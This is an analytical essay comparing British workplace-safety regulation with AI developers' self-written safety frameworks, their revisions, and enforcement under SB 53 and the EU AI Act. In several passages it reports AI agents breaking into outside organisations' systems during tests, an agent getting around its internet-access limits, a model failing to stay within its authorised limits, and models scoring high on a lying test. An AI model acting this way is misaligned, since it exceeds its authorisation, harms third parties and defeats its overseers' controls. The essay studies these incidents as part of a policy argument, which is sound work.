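The model uses no data from real companies, so it can't show how AI developers behave. It does show that wanting safety isn't enough if rivals can gain by ignoring it. The British law of 1974 dealt with this by imposing the same general duties on competing employers, so a firm that bought a machine guard could expect the law to require its rivals to have one too. AI developers have made public pledges, but no sanction is strong enough to remove the gain from breaking them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI is valued at $730 billion.

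### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards if its rivals don't match them. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

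A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, which could apply earlier. If a rival was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent protection, and its conduct posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. It would then also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. It described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

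The reasoning behind these clauses is that safeguards achieve little if the same danger is available elsewhere. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one model, refusing the same help from another protects few people. This reasoning is sound only if the second model adds no danger of its own. If the worry is that a model might escape its developer's control, two unsafe models are more dangerous than one.

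Even OpenAI's stricter version could lower standards across the industry. Suppose three equally capable developers have safeguards that score 9, 6 and 3 out of 10. If the first two rely on such a clause, it would let each drop to just above 3, since each would still be more protective than the third. The least careful developer would then set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

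The clauses resemble the successful strategy in the model, since a company that relaxes its safeguards when others refuse to cooperate reduces what they gain by refusing. But the strategy works only because the other side can join a pledge backed by a sanction. Without such a pledge, a developer that uses its clause weakens public protection and gets no promise from its rivals in return.

### Commitments at release time

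Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaigning group that tracks how AI companies change or break their safety policies. She argues that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies tend to put the release first. She chose her examples to make that case, so they don't show how often companies keep their commitments in such conflicts.

The clearest example is xAI, which published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model lied 49 per cent of the time, just inside the limit. The limit may have begun to influence development, or the company may have been aiming for a score just below it.

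In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act independently over long periods. The company admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

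Google released an upgraded version of its Deep Think system the same month. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model still applied. The company later said it had done additional safety evaluations before the launch. Gallagher suspects that the upgrade ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later.

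In all three cases the company settled a doubtful question in favour of release. Production pressure would have that effect, but so might an honest disagreement about a badly written rule. Outsiders would need to see the internal discussions to know which was the cause.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the original pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate with public safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

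Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Crossing a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown, so the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

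Karnofsky was defending a decision, so his account isn't impartial, but it is still useful evidence because he admits that the pressure reached the people judging the risk. The promise to pause could have stayed in the document, unbroken, while the tests for when to pause became more lenient. A strict rule is therefore not always safer than a weaker one if the company bound by it also judges whether it applies.

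The best argument for the rewrite is that a careful company helps nobody by dropping out of the race. In the model, a safe company with an unsafe rival gets almost nothing, and the rival takes the prize. Withdrawing a promise openly is also better than keeping it on paper and finding ways around it. But these are reasons to seek a pledge that binds rivals too. The new condition makes a pause most likely when Anthropic is well ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by pausing and faces the least competitive pressure not to.

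In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that voluntary safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic kept its pledge for about two and a half years, so "easily" may be unfair. Gallagher calls Anthropic's earlier policy the strongest commitment any frontier developer had made, and concludes that it failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She also points out that Anthropic had met SB 53 with a separate, less detailed document, so the detailed commitments in its main policy had no legal force.

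The rewrite is strong evidence for the objection, because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety than its rivals, and its own staff named competition as a reason for dropping its most demanding promise. No similar admission survives from the British firms Robens had in mind.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, developers gave up time and at least one product for safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an outside company's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The company also stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold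 until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

A longer interruption may have begun in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

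Anthropic also suspended some of its work. It disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

By early October, OpenAI's August pauses were over. It had started releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had given no end date for the September pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra was still shelved.

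These decisions refute the strongest version of the objection, that competition always defeats a safety commitment. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product while it still faced competition. If critics dismissed every such decision as public relations, no act of restraint could count as evidence against the objection.

The pauses are weaker evidence against the claim that production pressure wins unless something counters it. Most of them followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies and drawn public criticism, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the companies. Employers, too, often take more care after a serious accident. Alarm about an incident fades while production pressure continues, so how long the restraint lasts matters more than its announcement. The August pauses lasted weeks, and a major release followed within days.

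The shelved model is the best counterexample, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and held the model back before any customer could use it. But the decision came in the same month as another incident and a wider pause, so it can't show what the company would have done in a quiet year. A better test would be whether OpenAI holds back such a model after a rival has released one of similar ability and public attention has moved on.

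### Misconfigured tests

Anthropic described the tests in which its models breached other organisations as misconfigured, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). As a result, a model that should have attacked only a simulated target reached a real one. This explanation resembles blaming a factory accident on inattention, and critics of Robens might suspect that it also hides the pressure to produce.

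The explanation may be correct. A wrong setting can be the immediate cause of an incident, just as the worker in the invented example did put a hand into a running machine. The explanation also suggests a more useful remedy than the apathy diagnosis did, because an engineer can correct a setting or add a barrier that works even when someone makes a mistake, while a poster about alertness does not remove the danger. The companies also paused training, which they would have had no reason to do if they had treated the incidents as mere slips.

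Calling the mistake a "misconfiguration" doesn't explain why nobody caught it. The tests at fault went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, so a single moment of carelessness probably doesn't explain them all. Production pressure may have left staff short of time as a release approached. Or they may have had plenty of time but failed to imagine that a model would leave the test, since few people had experience with models that could.

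The published accounts of the AI incidents do not establish whether production pressure contributed to them. METR's independent investigation of OpenAI's July incident concentrated on what the agents did and how they reasoned. Nichols and Armstrong learned about production pressure from the injured workers. An investigator of the AI incidents would similarly have to ask the engineers who set up the tests what deadlines they had, whether anyone had asked for more time, and what answer they got.

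## Standards written by the companies they bind

A frontier developer can rewrite its own safety framework, unlike a foreman behind schedule, who may ignore a rule about stopping a machine but can't change it. Critics of self-regulation would expect a company that can rewrite its own standard to end up with one that permits whatever it already wanted to do.

The objection to loosely worded standards holds only if nobody outside the company can overrule its reading of them. British employers have worked under loosely worded duties since 1974, and courts can still convict employers who breach them.

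### The case for flexible standards

Robens had a good case against detailed rules. If a rule about a chemical process took five years to issue, factories could have changed the process by then.

Detailed rules also limited what inspectors could enforce. Ashton quotes the committee's complaint that inspectors depended on a mass of regulations "unrelated to any over-riding general requirement" and had no authority to go beyond them. An inspector who found a dangerous practice that no regulation mentioned could advise the employer to stop but had no rule to enforce.

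Robens argued in his 1970 book that such law kept managers focused on its minimum requirements. Sirrs reports that employers' organisations used the same argument against compulsory safety committees, which they thought would encourage firms to meet the legal requirement and go no further.

The committee therefore preferred codes of practice, which were easier to revise and could aim above the minimum. It admitted that this meant "some degree of recession from direct Parliamentary control".

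Part of the case, though, was about slow government rather than rules themselves. The committee itself recommended a simpler consultation procedure. A government that could issue a regulation in six months would have less reason to leave the details to companies.

### The unions' objection

In August 1970 C. R. Dale of the TUC told the committee that Britain should keep its specific laws because general requirements were harder to enforce. The TUC's written evidence added that if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties, "safety standards would suffer". Baldwin later made a similar criticism, that the committee was starry-eyed about rules and enforcement.

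If a regulation requires a guard over a particular blade, an inspector can check by looking at the blade. If the law requires only that the employer keep workers reasonably safe, the employer can defend a missing guard by saying that it would slow the machine, that the workers are trained and that nobody has been hurt. The inspector then has to win an argument about risk and cost against someone who knows the machine better.

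Dale was right that general duties take more work to enforce, but how much this helps the employer depends on who has the burden of proof. A vague duty favours the employer when the inspector must prove that fitting a guard was reasonable. When the employer must prove that it was not, the vagueness makes the defence harder.

Inspectors also kept their specific rules. The 1974 Act allowed ministers to make regulations alongside the general duties, and Ashton notes that these regulations could omit the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", which qualify the duties.

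### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Ashton describes the phrase "reasonably practicable" as the concession needed to get the general duties into law. Judges had already given it a strict meaning, although it sounds like a loophole. The leading case, from 1949, involved the National Coal Board, which Robens later ran. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could escape liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". An employer must therefore take a precaution even if the burden somewhat outweighs the risk.

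HSE tells inspectors applying this test to disregard whether a particular firm can afford a precaution, because its competitors must meet the same standard. It also tells them not to assume that a practice is good because the whole industry follows it. A firm may relax its precautions when circumstances change, but only if the risk stays as low as is reasonably practicable. HSE cites a 1993 ruling that "risk", in the section of the Act that protects the public, means the possibility of danger, so an employer can commit an offence before anyone is hurt. If HSE and an employer disagree, a court decides.

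Under Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an accused employer must also prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Hansard (1975) records that an MP asked to move this burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. In 2008 the House of Lords held that prosecutors need to prove only that the employer did not achieve the required result, according to a solicitors' association's summary of the judgment (LCCSA, *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors*, 2008). Prosecutors do not have to identify specific breaches of duty, but they must give the defendant fair notice of the case.

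Britain answered much of Dale's objection by making the company, which knows the most about the risk, justify what it did, though someone still has to bring the prosecution.

The test would change the decision in the earlier invented example, where a self-interested company skipped $6 billion of extra testing that was worth $10 billion to society. If a court accepted those figures, the company would have to do the testing, since it costs less than the harm it prevents. The company might have to do it even if it cost $15 billion, because it could refuse only if the cost were grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

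The figures are the weak point, because nobody can demonstrate that a model adds a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. HSE concedes that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. With the burden of proof on the developer, however, that uncertainty would count against launching. A developer that put the risk at 0.25 per cent would have to persuade a judge that this estimate was right.

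### Goal, threshold, test and verdict

A British employer chooses how to meet a goal that Parliament has set, and a court can rule that the employer has failed to meet it. For some dangerous installations, the Health and Safety Executive checks earlier and can reject an operator's safety case if the design leaves a risk that the operator could reasonably have reduced.

A developer that acts on its own framework chooses the goal itself when it decides which harms are severe enough to count. It also sets the capability threshold, designs the test that shows whether a model has reached it, and announces the verdict, and it can amend all four.

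A framework is fundamentally different from a general duty because the company it binds can amend it. A British firm that relaxes a precaution must still meet a legal standard it didn't write, whereas a developer that relaxes its framework changes the standard itself. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause by amending its policy, so the removal could not count as a breach of that policy.

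Two laws limit this freedom. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework but doesn't stop it from weakening that framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how European law goes further. A developer whose models pose systemic risks can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, and it must then give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. An outside body therefore influences what the framework contains, but this will matter little unless the Office is willing to find a framework inadequate.

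### What would prove that a model had crossed a threshold?

OpenAI still has much to decide after it publishes a standard. For example, its High threshold for biology and chemistry depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and the company has to judge what counts as meaningful.

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment. For example, OpenAI could recruit 200 novices and give half of them the model and the other half only tools available in 2021. Everyone would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. Ten people might succeed without the model and sixteen with it.

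The model seems to have raised the success rate by 6 percentage points, but the groups were so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +15 points. The model may not have helped the novices at all, or it may have more than doubled their chances of success.

OpenAI would have to decide whether an improvement of 6 points is "meaningful", whether the harmless tasks were a fair substitute and what to do about the uncertainty. The threshold's wording allows OpenAI either to treat the model as below High unless there is proof that it has crossed the threshold, or to add the safeguards unless there is proof that it has not.

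In February 2026, OpenAI read an ambiguous clause of its framework in favour of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. The August approach was more cautious and close to the British burden of proof, but OpenAI chose it itself and could choose differently next time.

A fixed burden of proof would also have drawbacks. OpenAI would need almost 1,000 people in each group to narrow this experiment's margin of error to 3 points either way, and a trial that size might delay a harmless model for months. A regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence, but then the regulator, not OpenAI, would be making that concession.

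OpenAI makes its threshold harder to evade by comparing models with the tools of 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as models improve. If it compared each model with the best one already on the market, every developer could release something slightly more dangerous than the last model without ever crossing the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could collectively weaken standards. HSE guards against the same drift by refusing to treat universal practice as good practice.

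### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them from SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed how much twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria that they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

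Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would score 51 per cent overall. The gap between the median and this combined best practice varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Median | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
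| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (tolerances and thresholds) | 17% | 28% |

Even a combination of all twelve companies' best practices would be weak on risk analysis. Every company scored below 25 per cent on saying how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. This may be partly because nobody yet knows how to reliably quantify some of these risks.

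The gap is widest in governance, where that excuse doesn't work because a company can appoint an auditor without waiting for a scientific advance. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

The wording of the frameworks also supports Dale's complaint about general requirements. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. It is hard for an outsider to show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping others hold them to account.

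The scores depend on a demanding benchmark that Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write. A different group might weight the criteria differently. The governance marks are harder to dispute than the overall percentages, because anyone can check whether a framework provides for an internal audit.

A score of this kind cannot show whether a company does what it writes. The paper lists this among its limitations, and adds that it assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could score well and ignore its framework, just as a British firm could write an excellent safety policy and not follow it.

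A company may also do more than it writes down, and the law can encourage it to write down less. Because SB 53 makes a developer's framework binding, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less than it intends to do. To comply with the law, Anthropic used a document less detailed than its main policy. Scores could therefore fall while safety improved. Scores also go out of date quickly, because a company can rewrite its framework after it has been scored, as Anthropic has since done.

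Frequent rewriting would matter less if outsiders could tell whether a change strengthened or weakened a company's commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend that a company state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. If the company later raised that limit, everyone could see that it had lowered its standard. Without a stated limit, a company can describe almost any revision as an adaptation to new knowledge.

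### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more careful defence of flexibility. It argues that regulation of frontier AI should begin mostly with principles and become more specific over time. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well to change and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement and writing some as rules from the start.

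Their reasoning resembles Robens's. The risks are changing quickly and many safety practices are immature, so detailed rules from a regulator now would probably be bad. Developers are in the best position to invent better practices. Regulators, with limited expertise and information, will find it easier to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to prescribe them.

The proposal offers little support for keeping standards voluntary. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They would therefore make the principles mandatory from the beginning, have regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and urgently build regulators' capacity. A voluntary framework has the flexibility of their first stage without the obligation or the oversight. SB 53 adds an obligation, but only to follow a framework that the developer wrote.

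They assume that regulators lack the expertise for close oversight, so their plan also depends on regulators gaining it quickly. If governments adopted the principles but postponed building that expertise, the companies would go on judging themselves, now with official approval. The move from principles to rules also needs a deadline, because companies that benefit from loose principles have an incentive to say it is too early for firmer ones.

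Some voluntary commitments look ready to become binding. Most published frameworks already include capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release, so a regulator could require both from every frontier developer without devising new requirements. But this would only bring other developers up to current industry practice, which may itself be poor.

### Is speed a better excuse for AI?

Speed is a stronger argument for self-regulation in AI than it was in factories, at least for technical details. A government that started drafting a regulation in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework, and took the five years Robens complained of would finish in September 2028. Anthropic has already been through nine versions of its policy. A 2023 rule that named particular tests would probably be useless by now.

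Developers may need to change their frameworks quickly, but that doesn't show they should be free to approve the changes themselves. A regulator could let them tighten their frameworks immediately and require its consent before they loosened them. This rule would sometimes be awkward to apply, because a revision can tighten one safeguard while relaxing another, and a developer should be able to drop a safeguard that doesn't work. Under the British approach, the developer could make such a change but, if challenged, would have to prove that the risk was still as low as reasonably practicable.

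The speed of AI development is also irrelevant to many of the standards the frameworks lack. A rule barring the executive in charge of a launch from judging its safety tests would have made sense in a chemical plant in 1972, and it would not go out of date when a new model came out.

Fast progress is a reason to commit to thresholds earlier. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI could be irreversible. Dangerous abilities may also appear before adequate safeguards exist. A developer that waits to see what a new model can do before deciding how much risk is acceptable will make that decision when the product is finished and a launch date is set.

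## Weak enforcement

A British employer that leaves workers in danger must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, but only if an inspector prosecutes it. Inspectors rarely prosecuted before 1974, and the Robens committee wanted prosecution to remain a last resort. Critics object that employers will neglect a legal duty they don't expect anyone to enforce.

This objection holds only if some companies obey the law mainly because they fear the consequences of breaking it. Tombs and Whyte add that governments are likely to let enforcement weaken, so a system that works when Parliament creates it may not work twenty years later. Many of the AI developers' promises never had an enforcer.

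### Negotiated compliance

Britain's first factory inspectors, who started work in 1833, had considerable legal powers, including the right to enter a factory at any time. They prosecuted less and less as the century went on. Sirrs, drawing on the historian Peter Bartrip, writes that they came to rely on negotiated compliance, in which inspectors persuade employers to obey the law and rarely take them to court. An inspector who found an unguarded machine would typically explain the danger, ask for a guard and come back later to check.

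Most of the inspectors' reasons for this did not concern safety. There were few inspectors, and the Home Office, which employed them, disliked conflict. Many factory owners were also magistrates, and inspectors were reluctant to prosecute men of that class.

The socio-legal scholar W. G. Carson argued that breaches of factory law came to seem a lesser kind of crime because a special inspectorate dealt with them instead of the police. He called this the "conventionalization" of factory crime. It could easily sustain itself, since offences that inspectors rarely prosecute look minor, which makes prosecuting them seem harsh.

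Factory offences probably came to seem trivial more because they were rarely prosecuted than because a separate inspectorate, rather than the police, enforced the law. Customs officers aren't police either, yet most people regard smuggling as a crime.

In 1970 the chief inspector of factories, John Plumbe, defended persuasion as practical. He wrote that Britain could no more post an inspector permanently in every factory than make every fifth car a police car. He also warned that if inspectors prosecuted every breach they could prove, firms would stop asking them for advice, and standards would fall in most workplaces.

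Plumbe's first argument shows only that inspectors will miss most breaches, which supports heavier penalties as much as it supports gentler inspectors. His second argument is better, because an inspector who visits once every few years depends heavily on what the firm chooses to reveal.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to combine persuasion with punishment in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Their enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's responses from mildest at the base to most severe at the tip. The regulator begins with advice and moves up to warnings, fines and prosecution only if the company fails to respond. At the tip, it takes away the company's ability to offend, for example by revoking its licence. Tombs and Whyte quote Braithwaite's summary that the strategy "tries persuasion first, then deterrence when that fails".

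Ayres and Braithwaite also applied the idea to the rules themselves. They argued that a government should first let an industry regulate itself, then move to enforced self-regulation if that fails.

In the pyramid, persuasion depends on the threat of the penalties above it. Suppose a machine guard costs £10,000 and a prosecution would cost the employer £50,000. If inspectors prosecute 30 per cent of the employers who ignore their advice, ignoring it costs £15,000 on average, so a purely self-interested employer buys the guard. If they prosecute only 15 per cent, ignoring the same advice costs £7,500 on average, and the employer does without the guard.

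A low number of prosecutions is therefore hard to interpret. The threat of prosecution may be working so well that inspectors seldom need to carry it out, or employers may have stopped believing in it.

### Does persuasion work?

In 1990 and 1991 Keith Hawkins argued about this with Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs in the *British Journal of Criminology*. Pearce and Tombs attacked what they called the compliance school, the scholars who thought inspectors were right to rely mainly on persuasion. Hawkins, who had spent years studying how inspectors decide whether to prosecute, accused them of attacking a position that nobody held. He made the accusation in the title of his first reply with the term "Aunt Sally", a fairground figure that people throw things at.

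The compliance school and its critics disagreed partly about how common offences are. According to Tombs and Whyte, the compliance school would have inspectors pursue only a few troublesome companies. If most companies routinely break the law, that leaves most offences alone. But Hawkins's later research showed why inspectors negotiate. They meet the employer face to face and have to get a particular hazard fixed, usually at some cost to the firm, and a court case may not get it fixed any sooner.

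An episode from the 1960s supports the critics. After the 1962 survey showed how many accidents employers were illegally failing to report, the government sent reminders, including a leaflet to factory occupiers. Sirrs reports that a second inquiry two years later found little progress. Employers still failed to report 40 per cent of accidents, and half of those in factories with fewer than 100 workers. Breaking this particular law was clearly routine. A leaflet is weak persuasion, though, and an inspector's visit might have achieved more.

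Neil Gunningham and Richard Johnstone wrote in 1999 that there was little evidence that either self-regulation or punishment worked. Tombs and Whyte reply that governments have hardly ever tried strict punishment, whereas continuing deaths and injuries show that self-regulation has failed. Their point about punishment is fair, but the deaths and injuries are weak evidence that self-regulation has failed. A strictly policed system would also have some deaths, and Pritchard (2004) notes in *Health and safety at work* that deaths and reported injuries had generally declined since 1972.

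### The threat behind the safety committees

The spread of joint safety committees in the late 1960s shows that persuasion can work better when backed by a threat. After years of official encouragement had failed, the TUC dropped its support for the voluntary approach and called for the committees to be made compulsory. The employers' confederation objected that a legal requirement would undermine the voluntary work already under way. Officials at the Ministry of Labour privately thought the employers' commitment "open to serious doubt".

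The ministry's threat in July 1966 was fairly mild. If progress over the next few years was unsatisfactory, the minister would seek powers to require joint consultation when Parliament next substantially revised the Factories Act. Even so, the number of committees rose by 69 per cent in three years.

Other things may have contributed, including the government's safety campaign. But that campaign had been running since the early 1960s, and the number of committees rose sharply only after the threat of a law. Employers who set up committees to avoid a law may have let them do very little, and nobody counted how many committees were useful.

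Barbara Castle then tried to carry out the threat. Her Bill would have let recognised unions appoint safety representatives in any workplace with at least ten employees. In workplaces with more than 100, the representatives could have required a safety committee. The Bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 1970 election. The Robens committee did not revive the proposal, and unions didn't gain the right to appoint representatives until 1977.

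### Regulatory degradation

Tombs and Whyte (2010) looked for regulatory degradation in the enforcement record after the Robens system had been running for 25 years. They argue that if the government withdraws inspectors and unions are weak, only the market is left to make firms take care, which can happen without the repeal of any law.

They trace the withdrawal to a series of official policies. In 2000 a new safety strategy warned that enforcement must not come at the expense of voluntary compliance. In 2005 the Treasury-commissioned Hampton Review recommended cutting inspections by up to a third across all regulators, and the Health and Safety Commission promised a 33 per cent cut. A 2007 code told regulators to intervene only when there was "a clear case for protection".

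The enforcement figures fell sharply over the same period:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HSE prosecutions | 1999/2000 to 2007/08 | Fell by half |
| Enforcement notices | 2002/03 to 2007/08 | Fell by 42% |
| Investigations of major injuries | 2001/02 to 2006/07 | Fell by 43% |
| Frontline inspectors | April 2003 to April 2008 | Fell by 12%, from 1,508 to 1,333 |

Tombs and Whyte measure the first two falls from peak years, which makes the falls look steeper. Notices had risen by a third in the five years before 2002/03, so much of the later fall only reversed that rise. But prosecutions were still 37 per cent lower in 2007/08 than ten years earlier. The figures also leave out local authorities, which, as Pritchard explains, enforce safety law in shops, restaurants and offices.

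The loss of inspectors explains only part of the decline in prosecutions. Between 2002/03 and 2007/08, prosecutions fell by 38 per cent and the number of inspectors by 12 per cent, so the average inspector brought about 30 per cent fewer prosecutions. One inspector told Tombs and Whyte that "being a good thief taker counts for nothing".

The number of improvement notices, which give an employer time to put a fault right, fell by 44 per cent in the last five years of the study, slightly more than prosecutions did. If inspectors had been replacing prosecution with persuasion, we would expect them to have issued at least as many of these notices as before. The fall suggests that a government that discourages prosecution also weakens the milder measures that were supposed to replace it.

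Tombs and Whyte show that enforcement declined, but they don't claim that any particular policy caused a particular fall in enforcement, or that more people died. They write that this would need a longer analysis, which the official injury figures are too flawed to support. Judging whether weaker enforcement led to more harm to workers requires evidence on whether inspections prevent injuries.

### The promises of 2023

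In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, but no one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

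Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later tried to check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, such as having a programme to detect insider threats. For each one, a company scored 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and commitment. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

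The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, and Apple scored lowest with 13. For the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. They also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and some of the sixteen have few model weights of their own to protect. But the high scores are generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, including eight that make no models that produce them. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some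 abuse.

The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because the study has no comparable figures from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did only because of a commitment.

Where the companies did well is more informative than the average. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which is also advertising. Only Anthropic gave any sign of having a programme to detect insider threats. Such a programme costs money, and customers seldom see it. This is the pattern to expect if companies keep the promises that suit them and nobody enforces the rest, although the need for secrecy could explain part of it.

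### What the law can now enforce

California's SB 53 has allowed a state official to sue over some of these promises since 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, these large developers must follow their safety frameworks and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

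Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

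The definition of a critical incident has a significant gap, because a developer's loss of control over a model does not count by itself unless it results in death or bodily injury. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. It would therefore count only under another part of the definition, for example if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its safety controls. Britain's general duties don't have this gap because they cover dangers as well as injuries.

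The penalty, at most $1 million per violation, is also too small to deter a large developer by itself. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a company earned $10 billion by launching a model early, the attorney general would have to prove 10,000 violations, each at the maximum penalty, to cancel that gain. Bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine, but it already had a reputation to protect under a voluntary framework.

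New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act is tougher. It lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing.

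The White House accord of September 2026 went back to voluntary promises. Senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed it with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is a self-described "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls".

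| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
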